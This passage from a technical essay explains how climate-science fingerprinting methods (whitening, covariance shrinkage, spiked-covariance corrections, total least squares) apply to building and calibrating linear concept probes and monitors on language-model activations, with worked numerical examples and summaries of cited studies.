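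Activations transform in the opposite way to output vectors, as patterns do to filters. The causal inner product of two activation differences a and b is therefore aᵀCov(γ)b. Whitening uses aᵀΣ⁻¹b, so using the causal inner product is equivalent to setting Σ = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

If we add a to the final activation, each token's score changes by aᵀγ, and aᵀCov(γ)a is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary. A direction counts as long if moving along it changes the relative scores of tokens a lot, whether or not activations often vary that way. This may be a sensible measure for steering, but it doesn't measure how much a probe's score varies from text to text, so we can't use it to compute a confidence interval. It also gives the rarest token the same weight as the most common one, and it is defined at the final layer, whereas many concept directions come from middle layers.

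Nguyen and Leng apply it to differences between the activations of paired prompts. They divide each difference by its length in this measure and add up the results. The matrix then affects only how much each pair counts, so it would not change the direction if all pairs had the same difference.

### One mean difference, two probes

Suppose a company computes the mean difference (6, 3) from product reviews and wants to monitor customer messages for the same sentiment. In this invented example, sentiment also shifts the activations of messages by (6, 3), but the two coordinates vary independently in messages, with variances 6 and 3. With messages as control texts, the probe is (6/6, 3/3) = (1, 1). With reviews it was (2, −1). The two probes are 72 degrees apart, and their second coordinates have opposite signs.

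| Control texts | Covariance, by rows | Probe, up to scale | d′ on reviews | d′ on messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | (5, 4), (4, 5) | (2, −1) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Messages | (6, 0), (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Half of each | (5.5, 2), (2, 4) | (4, 1) | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Each probe is best on the kind of text that supplied its covariance, and the mixed one is a compromise. Weighting by a covariance from the wrong kind of text can be worse than not weighting. On messages, the review probe has a lower d′ than the unweighted mean difference, which has a d′ of 2.9.

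Estimating the noise from reviews also makes the intervals too narrow for messages. The reviews give a standard deviation of 0.33 for the estimated amount of the concept in one text, but on messages the same probe's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.58. With Gaussian noise, a nominal 95% interval based on the reviews would contain the true amount for only about 74% of messages.

A single variance multiplier would not fix this, because the reviews have a third of the messages' variance along the review probe but twice the messages' variance along (1, 1). The latent-factor model leaves out this kind of difference in covariance structure.

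### Cleaning emotion vectors with neutral text

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, use neutral text to remove noise from concept directions. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion they took the average activation over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. They took enough of the leading components to explain 50% of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. If the columns of U are these components, the cleaned vector is

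(I − UUᵀ)Δμ

Cleaning is a cruder form of weighting by the inverse covariance. The closed-form probe divides the mean difference's component along each noise axis by the noise variance along that axis. Cleaning removes the components along the leading axes and leaves the others unchanged.

Hannart proposed the same operation for climate data. Many climate studies had kept only the leading patterns of the control runs, because the rest can't be estimated reliably from a small number of runs. Hannart instead removes the leading patterns, which are by definition the noisiest, and fits what is left by ordinary least squares. This gives the filter (I − VVᵀ)x, where x is the fingerprint and the columns of V are the leading patterns. The formula for a cleaned emotion vector is the same, except that x is the mean difference. In a test with 275 dimensions, the first 20 patterns contained 55% of the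 noise variance but only 8% of the variance of the human-caused signal. Removing them doubled the signal-to-noise ratio, while keeping only those 20 cut it by a factor of seven.

The gain depends on the signal having little overlap with the leading patterns. In the reviews, the long axis of the ellipse holds 90% of the noise variance, but also 90% of the squared length of the mean difference. Cleaning leaves (1.5, −1.5), which has a d′ of 2.1, slightly worse than the uncleaned mean difference's 2.3 and well below the probe's 3. In Li and Li's latent-factor analysis, with one forcing and one large noise pattern, it is best to remove the pattern completely when the signal has no component along it, and to keep more of the pattern's weight as the overlap grows.

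Sofroniew and colleagues report that cleaning reduced fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also held without it. Later studies have used the same 50% rule with very different control texts. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The original neutral transcripts are unpublished, so Hollowell generated 500 new dialogues from the published prompt. Cleaning with these removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses 40 neutral stories, and *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses 250. In the 250-story study, the cleaned vectors gave the correct emotion an average rank of 3.9 out of 23, compared with 12 for guessing. There is no such figure for uncleaned vectors, so the result does not show that cleaning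 helped.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared raw and cleaned directions in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, using two small Qwen2.5 models and 12,810 neutral examples. Cleaning raised the AUROC for telling one emotion from the others, averaged over layers and eight emotions, from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger. They also steered the models with the difference between the positive and the negative emotions. For a push of the same size, the cleaned direction changed the model's preference between the answers "positive" and "negative" about three to eight times as much as the raw one.

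However, cleaning did not consistently help sentiment probes trained on a text's scores along all eight emotion vectors. On tweets, the smaller model's probe was 88.7% accurate with the raw vectors and 88.0% with the cleaned ones. A plausible reason is that a trained probe can combine the eight scores so that their shared noise cancels, so cleaning the vectors first adds little.

At the layers Khan and colleagues used, a single component explained more than 99% of the neutral variance in both models, so the 50% rule removed only that component. One direction is unlikely to capture nearly all the differences between neutral comments, so this component probably reflects something about the model.

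### Noise that the model uses

The likely explanation is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

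According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these values stay nearly the same from one input to another. But Khan and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text, so a fixed spike at one token contributes half as much to the average when the text is twice as long. This variation can look like noise, and their largest "noise" component may therefore mostly measure comment length.

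Massive activations also seem to have a function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early blocks of the network and links them to attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected channel for the answer. The large values reappeared inside the new channel, and the paper interprets this as evidence that the models need them.

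The same is true of much ordinary variation. Activations differ between French and English, or between code and conversation, because predicting the next token depends on those differences. A difference that one researcher treats as noise may be the concept another is studying.

Noise seems to be meaningful in climate science too. El Niño is noise for someone estimating the effect of greenhouse gases, but it is the signal for someone making a seasonal forecast. The two fields differ in where the distribution of the noise comes from. The strength and frequency of El Niño are facts about the Earth, so a control run can get them wrong, and the multipliers in the latent-factor model estimate by how much. By contrast, how much activations vary between French and English depends on how many French texts the researcher included. Without any French texts, the estimated variance along the direction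 separating the two languages may be close to zero, and the probe can put a large weight on that direction. There is a true covariance to compare the estimate with only once someone has specified which texts the probe is for.

### What departures from the Gaussian model do

Massive activations distort any rule based on a share of total variance. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the leading direction. The 50% rule for cleaning can therefore stop after one huge component and leave the ordinary noise untouched.

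A covariance also poorly describes a coordinate that is very large at a few tokens and ordinary everywhere else. If the control activations include such tokens, the estimated variance is huge and the probe gives the coordinate almost no weight. If they don't, the probe may give it some weight, and the probe's score can then jump when such a token appears in use. Choosing control data therefore means choosing token positions as well as texts. Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token of each text. Even there, the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so no fixed amount of noise suits all models.

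The evidence on the rest of the distribution is mixed. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail a test of normality, and that the values in one layer have two peaks. Failing the test doesn't show that the departure from normality is large. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that activations mostly have a single peak and are close to Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers, where extreme values are more common than a Gaussian predicts. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) offers a reason why heavy tails would survive. Mixing many coordinates makes their distribution more Gaussian, but residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, preserve the non-Gaussian parts.

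Heavy tails matter more for a monitor that flags individual texts than for an estimate that combines many data points. Li and Li repeated their simulations with noise from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with five degrees of freedom, and the methods' relative performance changed little. Each of their estimates combines hundreds of data points, so no single extreme value has much influence. But suppose a monitor flags any text that scores more than three standard deviations above the average for texts without the concept. With Gaussian noise, it would wrongly flag 0.13% of the texts without the concept. With Student's t noise of the same variance, it would wrongly flag 0.59%, more than four times as many.

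Dependence on context is harder to deal with. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as many local Gaussians, each with its own center and main directions of variation. If that description is right, a single Σ averages over regions and may fit none of them well. Li and Li may have had the same problem when they used one multiplier for a whole hemisphere.

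The mean difference can change as well. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts were mostly stable. A factuality direction estimated from isolated statements could therefore give the wrong sign late in a conversation, and no choice of Σ would correct it.

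### Naming the texts

The best way to resolve these problems is to specify which texts the probe is for. The covariance of a model's activations is defined only for a particular set of texts and token positions, such as the last token of one product's customer messages during one month. A company can estimate that covariance by sampling the messages, whereas climate scientists have to simulate the present climate without human influence because they can't observe it. Specifying the texts also determines which probe in the table to use. A monitor for messages should use (1, 1), and one for an equal mixture of reviews and messages should use (4, 1).

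There is some evidence that whitening works on new text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applied it to held-out activations from models with one to four layers. The variances of the coordinates were very unequal before whitening and much more even afterwards, judging by the median over eight text distributions. Equal variances don't make the noise Gaussian, so an alarm threshold should still come from the observed scores of texts without the concept.

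Real traffic will usually include some texts with the concept. By the formula for Σ_all, these texts don't change the probe's direction as long as the concept only shifts the average activation by Δμ, but they inflate the noise estimate. If a tenth of the customer messages contained the concept, the probe's apparent d′ would be 2.2 instead of 3, so the company would have to label a sample and remove the messages that contain the concept before computing an interval.

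Naming the texts also limits the result to how well a probe detects false claims in this traffic. The estimate goes out of date when the product or its users change, and it gives little assurance against someone who writes unusual messages to avoid the monitor. Estimating the model's "truth direction" in general would require a covariance over everything the model might read, which nobody can sample.

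## Regularizing the noise covariance

A researcher has to estimate Σ from a finite sample of the chosen control texts. Both the probe and the scaling factor use the inverse of Σ. The obvious estimate of Σ is the sample covariance S, the average product of deviations from the class averages, but with thousands of dimensions the inverse of S either doesn't exist or is a very inaccurate estimate of Σ⁻¹.

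### Why the sample covariance fails

Suppose we had only two of the negative reviews, (7, 7) and (1, 1). Their deviations are (3, 3) and (−3, −3), so every entry of S is 9. The two reviews don't differ in the direction (1, −1), so S has zero variance there and no inverse. The true variance in that direction is 1. A probe fitted as if S were correct would put all its weight on (1, −1), giving a d′ of 2.1 instead of 3.

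The same thing happens on a larger scale with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 texts, 500 per class. Deviations from the two class averages span at most 998 directions, which leaves at least 3,098 with an estimated variance of zero. The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, but the texts supply only 4.1 million numbers. Climate scientists also have too few samples. In the regional temperature analyses of Li and Li, each region had between 208 and 696 observed values but only 181 control segments.

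With somewhat more texts than dimensions, S is invertible but still inaccurate. Suppose the true noise variance is 1 in every direction, and let c = d/n be the ratio of dimensions to texts. The eigenvalues of S, which are the variances along its eigenvectors, then range from about (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². With 5,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, that range is about 0.009 to 3.6. Multiplying the data by the inverse of S therefore scales them by about 110 along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, where the correct factor is 1.

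We can work out what this costs a probe. Let D be the best possible d′, and suppose we know Δμ exactly and use w = S⁻¹Δμ. For Gaussian noise and large d and n, standard results on random matrices give

wᵀΔμ ≈ D² / (1 − c) and wᵀΣw ≈ D² / (1 − c)³

The probe's true d′ is the first quantity divided by the square root of the second, or D√(1 − c). If we also estimate the noise with S, the apparent d′ is D/√(1 − c). With 5,000 texts and D = 3, the apparent d′ is 7.1 and the true d′ is 1.3. With ten times as many texts as dimensions, the true d′ would still be 5% below D.

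### Keeping only the leading patterns

Let v₁, v₂, … be the axes of S, as vectors of length one, and s₁, s₂, … their eigenvalues, with the largest first. The climate studies that kept only the leading patterns, the practice Hannart reversed, used the first k axes in the filter

f = (v₁ᵀx / s₁)v₁ + … + (v_kᵀx / s_k)v_k

Keeping only k axes avoids dividing by eigenvalues near zero, but it discards any part of the signal outside those axes. The estimate also depends heavily on k, according to Li and Li. Katzfuss and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with a Bayesian model that averages over values of k, but it can be slow to compute and sensitive to the choice of prior.

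For the reviews, the two axes of the noise ellipse contribute equally to the squared d′ of 9, so keeping only the long axis lowers d′ from 3 to 2.1. The loss could be much larger for activations. When massive activations put 99% of the variance in one direction, a rule that keeps enough axes to explain 90% of the variance keeps only that direction.

### Linear shrinkage

Ribes and colleagues took their shrinkage method from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), who replaced S with ρS + λI and chose ρ and λ to minimize the expected squared difference from the true Σ. Multiplying the covariance by a constant doesn't change the scaling factor or the probe's direction, so we can divide by ρ, rename λ/ρ as λ, and write the estimate as S + λI.

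The filter's component along each axis is then the signal's component divided by sᵢ + λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the raw inverse. When λ is very large, the divisors are nearly equal and the filter points nearly along the pattern. For a concept direction, increasing λ therefore moves the result from the probe toward the mean difference.

In the two-review example, adding 2.25 to the diagonal of S happens to give exactly 2.25 times the true Σ, so shrinkage recovers the ideal probe, (2, −1). In more dimensions, adding the same amount to every eigenvalue generally can't correct them all.

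### The best λ depends on the target

Ledoit and Wolf's criterion measures error in the covariance, but climate scientists want a precise scaling factor. *Regularized Fingerprinting in Detection and Attribution of Climate Change* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and later work by Li and Li showed that these two aims require different amounts of shrinkage.

An invented example with three axes shows why. The true noise variances along the axes are 100, 1 and 1, and the signal is 1 along each. The sample gives the correct axes but variances of 120, 1.9 and 0.1.

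| Choice of λ | λ | True d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0 | 1.05 |
| Closest match to the true covariance | 0.21 | 1.14 |
| Highest signal-to-noise ratio | 3.5 | 1.37 |
| True covariance, for comparison | – | 1.42 |

The squared error in the covariance comes almost entirely from the first axis, where the sample variance is off by 20. But the filter gives that axis little weight and depends mainly on the two small variances. Errors in those variances barely affect the covariance criterion, and a regularization weight of 0.21 is too small to even the two variances out.

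To choose λ for the scaling factor, we need the variance of the scaling factor. With W = (S + λI)⁻¹ and one known fingerprint, the variance is

xᵀWΣWx / (xᵀWx)²

The unknown Σ still appears here, and replacing it with S makes the variance look too small. Li and Li derive a correction that needs only the control runs and the simulated fingerprints. For a single fingerprint without error, their formula simplifies to using S and then dividing the result by (1 − k/n)², where

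k = s₁/(s₁ + λ) + s₂/(s₂ + λ) + … + s_d/(s_d + λ)

An axis adds nearly 1 to k if its eigenvalue is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below, so k is the effective number of dimensions. Li and Li compute the corrected variance for a range of λ and choose the λ that gives the lowest variance. In their simulations, with 275 dimensions and 50 to 400 control runs, this choice gave substantially shorter intervals than Ledoit and Wolf's λ in settings where both sets of intervals had the desired coverage.

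The same correction applies to a probe. Its d′ is approximately

(1 − k/n) wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀSw)

For the unshrunk probe with 5,000 texts, k/n is 0.82, and the formula corrects the apparent separation from 7.1 to 1.3. But the formula assumes that we know Δμ. Errors in an estimated Δμ make the numerator too large, so measuring the separation on held-out labeled texts is safer.

Massive activations also make the usual scale for λ misleading. Li and Li suggest searching from 0.01 to 10 times the average eigenvalue of S. If one direction out of 4,096 holds 99% of the variance, the other eigenvalues average 0.01 times the overall average. The search would then start at a λ as large as the average noise variance in those other directions, and most values in the range would shrink the probe almost to the mean difference in every direction except the huge one. Setting the range from the median eigenvalue,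 or removing the huge direction first, would be better. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, the median should exclude the zero eigenvalues.

### Shrinking each eigenvalue separately

Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the axes of S but corrects each eigenvalue by a different amount. Li and colleagues use a formula from Ledoit and Wolf's later work, which replaces an eigenvalue s with

δ(s) = s / {[πcs f(s)]² + [1 − c − πcs H(s)]²}

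Here f is the density of the eigenvalues of S near s, and H is the Hilbert transform of that density, which is the average of 1/(t − s) over the eigenvalues t, divided by π. When s is small, H tends to be positive because most of the other eigenvalues are larger. This lowers the second square and raises δ. When s is large, H tends to be negative, which lowers δ. When there are far more texts than dimensions, c is close to zero and the formula leaves s almost unchanged.

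Li and colleagues aim this correction at the scaling factor rather than at the covariance. They prove that, in the limit of many dimensions and control runs, minimizing the variance of the scaling factors amounts to minimizing

[tr(Σ̂⁻¹ΣΣ̂⁻¹)/d] / [tr(Σ̂⁻¹)/d]²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and Σ̂ is the corrected estimate. In their simulations, the scaling factors' standard deviations were more than 10% smaller than with linear shrinkage. The advantage was clearest when the true covariance had little structure.

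The fingerprint doesn't appear in this criterion because the proof assumes its entries are random and independent, which gives it no particular relation to the noise axes. Real patterns may have such a relation. In the review example, 90% of the mean difference's squared length lies along the noisiest axis, so the correction that is best for a random pattern may not be best for this mean difference.

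A more recent method by Li and Li takes the actual fingerprints into account. They estimate the covariance with a polynomial in S, usually of degree three:

I + ℓ₁S + ℓ₂S² + ℓ₃S³

The degree-one case is linear shrinkage. The coefficients are chosen to minimize the estimated variance of the scaling factors without reversing the order of any two eigenvalues of S.

### A few strong patterns

All the shrinkage methods so far keep the axes of S, which are also wrong. Li and Li's latent-factor model, also called a spiked covariance, makes it possible to calculate how wrong. Let ℓ be the variance that one of its large patterns adds, σ² the variance of the background noise, and r = ℓ/σ². The usual estimate of ℓ is the matching eigenvalue of S minus the average of the remaining ones. Li and Li give its limit when d and n are both large:

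estimated ℓ → σ²[r + c(1 + r)/r]

The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true patterns tends to

√[(1 − c/r²) / (1 + c/r)]

Both formulas require r > √c. A weaker pattern doesn't stand out from the noise in S.

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 texts, c is 4, so only patterns with more than twice the background variance are detectable. If a pattern has r = 8, its estimated strength is 12.5, or 56% too high, and its estimated direction is off by 38 degrees. If we then remove the estimated pattern from a concept direction, an average of 37.5% of the variance from the true pattern remains in the direction's scores, assuming the concept direction has no special relation to the pattern.

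The bias in strength is easy to correct. If e is the estimated strength divided by σ², solving the first formula for r gives

r = {e − c + √[(e − c)² − 4c]} / 2

For e = 12.5 this returns 8. The error in the direction is much harder to correct without further assumptions, such as that the pattern involves only a few coordinates. Li and Li therefore keep the estimated directions but tune the weight of each one in the filter, again to minimize the variance of the scaling factors.

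In one of their simulations, with 260 dimensions and 100 control runs, the typical error of a scaling factor was 0.091 with this method, compared with 0.092 without the bias correction and 0.096 with linear shrinkage. Using the true covariance gave 0.085. These gains are modest, and the simulated noise came from the spiked model that the method assumes, which favors the method.

The correction matters more for the stated uncertainty. Without it, the intervals were too narrow in most settings. The example with r = 8 suggests why. The ideal filter gives the pattern's direction 1/9 of the weight it gives other directions, and the uncorrected filter gives it 1/13.5. Both weights are small, so the correction changes the filter little, but a 56% error in the variance can carry over into the interval.

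For activations, the model's main weakness is that it assumes equal noise outside a few patterns. Researchers can check this by plotting the eigenvalues of S. If the eigenvalues decline gradually, rather than a few standing out, shrinking each one separately is more appropriate.

### Tuning a probe

Many researchers already shrink the covariance without calling it that. Suppose we fit the labels (0 or 1) by least squares and add a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, a method known as ridge regression. With centered data and a share π of texts with the concept, the solution is

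w = π(1 − π)(S_all + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where S_all is the sample covariance of both classes pooled. As with the unshrunk probe, pooling affects only the length of w, so this is the linear-shrinkage probe. Logistic regression with the same penalty isn't identical to it, but the penalty plays a similar role.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much tuning the penalty in logistic regression helps. They used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, including movie reviews, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. For each layer, they fitted probes to 64% of the texts, chose the penalty strength λ by accuracy on another 16% (the validation texts), refitted on both sets and tested on the rest. Averaged over layers, the tuned probes were 81.9% accurate, compared with 78.3% for a preset λ and 74.7% for the mean difference. For the layer that did best on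 the validation texts, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 82.7%.

They also measured how stable the directions were by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the texts used for fitting and tuning, then re-estimating each direction. The median cosine between the re-estimated directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the preset one. Tuning therefore tended to improve both accuracy and stability, although the mean difference was even more stable. Any two repetitions share about 80% of their texts, so the cosines overstate how well directions from separate samples would agree.

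In a simplified Gaussian model, Gao and colleagues show that the cosine between two probes from independent samples is roughly the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction. A cosine of 0.81 between independent probes would suggest a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. The model also predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio of texts to dimensions. Gao and colleagues varied the number of texts in 12 settings with real activations and, using the best penalty from their grid, found a median correlation of 0.90 between predicted and measured accuracy.

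The lesson from climate science is to choose λ for the quantity one plans to report. For a monitor, this could be the share of concept-containing texts it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, which isn't the same as accuracy. The best λ for detection may be a poor choice for steering. Whatever the criterion, the final figure should come from texts that weren't used to choose λ.

Some studies instead fix λ in advance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure how well internal features separate repetitive from ordinary text, and sycophantic from other answers, in 23 models. They use a version of the Fisher score, ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ, which equals the squared d′ of the best probe. After aligning the features across models, they weight them by how reliably they match and by default replace the covariance with

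(1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr(Σ)/q)I, with λ = 0.1

where q is the number of features. The average score was 7.2 for repetition and 7.8 for sycophancy.

This kind of score is hard to interpret as a measure of class separation. For the reviews, the same shrinkage without the reliability weights gives a score of 7.9, although the shrunk probe achieves a squared d′ of 8.7 and the best possible is 9. How far the score falls short depends on how unequal the noise variances are, so two models with equally separable classes can get different scores. Measuring d′ on held-out texts avoids this problem.

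### Whitening before fitting a probe

Whitening may also make a probe less reliant on features that only happen to accompany the concept. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that, when the training classes are perfectly separable, the direction of a logistic regression probe approaches that of the max-margin classifier as the penalty approaches zero. The max-margin direction is that of the shortest vector w for which yᵢwᵀhᵢ ≥ 1 for every training text i, where hᵢ is the text's centered activation vector and yᵢ is its class label, 1 or −1.

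Requiring the shortest w favors directions with high variance. If v is the same classifier in whitened coordinates and sₖ are the eigenvalues of the pooled covariance, then

|w|² = v₁²/s₁ + v₂²/s₂ + …

For the same vᵢ, a direction with 100 times the variance adds a hundredth as much to the sum being minimized. Fitting the classifier after whitening minimizes v₁² + v₂² + … instead, which removes this preference for high-variance directions.

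Holstege and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with 1,000 training points. One "core" feature always matched the label. A "spurious" feature, on a scale five times as large, matched it 90% of the time in the training data but only 50% of the time in the test data. The remaining features were noise. Without whitening, the probe relied on the spurious feature for most points and used the noise features to fit the exceptions, so it did badly on the test data. With whitening based on nonlinear shrinkage, test accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than training points, and still well above the ordinary probe's when there were more.

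Whitening with the raw sample covariance failed when the number of noise features was close to the number of training points. The smallest eigenvalues are then close to zero, so whitening greatly magnifies a few noise features and the classifier uses them to fit the labels. The raw covariance worked better again when there were many more noise features than training points, because the classifier spread the fit over more features.

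On real data, the results were mixed. The main measure was accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and spurious feature. On the Waterbirds photographs, whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with only scaling each coordinate to unit variance. Whitening also helped on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs and the spurious feature is gender. It gave no significant gain on MultiNLI, the only text benchmark. The task there is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious feature is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task. The study therefore gives little evidence that whitening makes probes on text more robust.

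Nonlinear shrinkage didn't significantly outperform the raw covariance on any of the three benchmarks. All of them had more training examples than dimensions, and the probes also had a tuned penalty, which may have limited the damage from small eigenvalues.

### When the mean difference is confounded

Whitening worked so well on the synthetic data partly because the core feature was almost noiseless. Holstege and colleagues prove that, with more noise features than training points and large numbers of both, the weights after whitening approach

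core: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / [(1 + σ²)² − ρ²]

spurious: ρσ² / [(1 + σ²)² − ρ²]

Here σ² is the noise variance of both features, ρ is the training correlation between the label and the spurious attribute, and the second weight is for the spurious feature after rescaling it to the core feature's units. In their experiment σ² was 0.01 and ρ was 0.8, so the weights are 0.97 and 0.02. With σ² = 1, they would be 0.40 and 0.24. Leaving aside errors from the noise features, a probe with these last weights would be right on only 64% of the examples where the spurious attribute disagrees with the label, compared with 84% for a probe using the core feature alone.

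In the second case, whitening makes good use of the correlation in the training data, but that correlation is the problem. Suppose the mean difference is a + b, where a comes from sentiment and b from the greater length of the positive reviews. The probe is then

w = Σ⁻¹a + Σ⁻¹b

Better estimates of Σ improve both terms but don't remove the second. Whitening reduces the weight on length only if length also varies a lot within each class. If sentiment and length each shift their own coordinate by 1, and the noise variances are 1 for sentiment and 4 for length, the probe is (1, 0.25). But if reviews within each class are all about the same length, the noise variance for length might be only 0.25. The probe is then (1, 4), so whitening has made it mostly a length detector.

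## Errors in the fingerprint and errors in the labels

The pattern can also contain errors, which a better estimate of Σ doesn't correct. A climate fingerprint is averaged over a limited number of simulations, and a mean difference is computed from averages over a limited number of texts, so both contain sampling noise. The mean difference also depends on labels, some of which may be wrong. Climate scientists have worked out how sampling noise in the pattern affects a scaling factor, and most of their results also apply to probes. Label errors have no close counterpart in climate science, and their effect depends on whether they are random.

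### Why a noisy pattern shrinks the scaling factor

Let x̂ = x + η be the average of n simulations, where x is the true fingerprint and the error η has covariance Σ/n. Ordinary fingerprinting treats x̂ as exact and computes

β̂ = x̂ᵀΣ⁻¹y / x̂ᵀΣ⁻¹x̂

With y = βx + u, the numerator is βxᵀΣ⁻¹x on average, because η is independent of u and averages zero. The denominator is larger than it should be. After whitening, η has d independent coordinates, each with variance 1/n, so on average it adds d/n to the denominator. Writing S for xᵀΣ⁻¹x, the squared signal-to-noise ratio, we get for large d

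β̂ ≈ β × S / (S + d/n)

Noise in the fingerprint biases its regression coefficient toward zero, an effect statisticians call attenuation. This happens because the noise makes the fingerprint longer without making it resemble the observations any more closely.

Li and Li give about 50 simulations and 1,000 dimensions as typical of climate applications, which makes the noise term 20. If Σ were known, the scaling factor would shrink by 5% for a strong signal with S = 400 and by 69% for a weak one with S = 9, even though the weak signal would be detectable with an exact fingerprint.

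*Estimating signal amplitudes in optimal fingerprinting, part I* (Allen and Stott, 2003) measured the consequences in the Lorenz model, a chaotic system of three equations, with a slowly growing push added. The same equations produced both the "observations" and the "simulations", so the true scaling factor was 1. A test at the 5% level should wrongly place the factor below 1 only 5% of the time. With ensembles of one to four runs, ordinary regression did so in up to 21% of cases. With noisier data and a single run, it did so in more than half. In a real study, each of these errors would have looked like evidence that the climate model exaggerates the response.

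Attenuation does not create false detections, because a factor of zero stays zero when multiplied by anything. Allen and Stott similarly argue that wrong patterns in general reduce the power of a detection test but rarely cause a false positive, though they matter a great deal when interpreting the size of the factor.

### Attenuation in a probe

For a mean difference, the noise term is 2d/n, where n is now the number of texts per class, because each of the two averages contributes Σ/n. Suppose S = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ = 9, as for the reviews, with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 texts per class. Suppose also that we know Σ, perhaps from a very large set of control texts. The noise term is then 8.2, and the estimated amount of the concept in a new text is on average

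9 / (9 + 8.2) = 0.52

of its true value. This assumes that μ₀, the average activation without the concept, is also known. If we estimate μ₀ from the same negative texts that went into the mean difference, the two errors are correlated, and new texts average 0.24 without the concept and 0.76 with it. The gap between them is still 0.52.

The average β̂ can therefore drop from 1 on the texts used to fit the probe to about half on new texts because of sampling noise alone, even if the new texts come from the same source. Anyone who uses this average on another data set to check whether a direction generalizes should first work out how large a drop to expect from attenuation.

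Noise can also distort comparisons between concepts. Suppose a researcher estimates an anger direction from 1,000 texts per class and a fear direction from 200, and S is 9 for both. The noise term for fear is 41, so estimates of fear are 0.18 of their true value. A text with equal amounts of both emotions would seem to contain almost three times as much anger as fear.

Attenuation doesn't matter if the aim is only to rank texts with one fixed probe, because multiplying every score by 0.52 leaves their order unchanged. It also doesn't affect a threshold set from the observed scores of new texts. The noise in the direction does make the ranking worse, lowering d′ from 3 to 2.2 and AUROC from 0.98 to 0.94, but rescaling the scores can't fix that.

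One simple correction is to subtract the noise term, 2d/n, from the denominator. If D̂ is the estimated mean difference, D̂ᵀΣ⁻¹D̂ − 2d/n equals S on average. The other is to score held-out labeled texts and divide all scores by the gap between the two class averages. This second correction also works when Σ is uncertain, so it is usually the better choice for a language model. Climate scientists can't use it because they observe only one Earth, and its scaling factor is unknown.

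Researchers can also make the noise term less important by strengthening the signal. Allen and Stott describe early studies that took their fingerprints from simulations of the mid-21st century, when the warming is large enough to make the noise negligible. The counterpart for language models would be to use texts that express a concept very strongly. If this doubled the mean difference, S would be 36 and the factor would rise to 0.81. But Allen and Stott warn that in a nonlinear system the pattern of the response can change with the size of the forcing, so a direction estimated from furious texts may not be the best one for mild irritation.

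### Total least squares

Allen and Stott's remedy was total least squares, which treats the fingerprint as noisy too. If β is the true factor, the residual y − βx̂ equals u − βη. When a single simulation has s² times the variance of the observations, this residual has covariance (1 + s²β²/n)Σ. Total least squares divides by that factor, choosing the β that minimizes

(y − βx̂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − βx̂) / (1 + s²β²/n)

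With several fingerprints, the denominator contains one such term for each. If s² is zero, the fingerprint is exact and the method reduces to ordinary fingerprinting. Suppose we plot each whitened value of y against the matching value of x̂, scaled so that both have equal noise. Ordinary regression then fits a line by minimizing the vertical distances from the points to the line, while total least squares minimizes the perpendicular distances.

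The formula assumes that both errors have the same covariance up to a known scale, s². Allen and Stott note that instrument errors and flaws in the model's physics need not follow the same pattern.

In the Lorenz experiment, total least squares removed the bias toward low factors. Its error rates were somewhat below 5% in the first setting and somewhat above 5% in the noisier setting with small ensembles.

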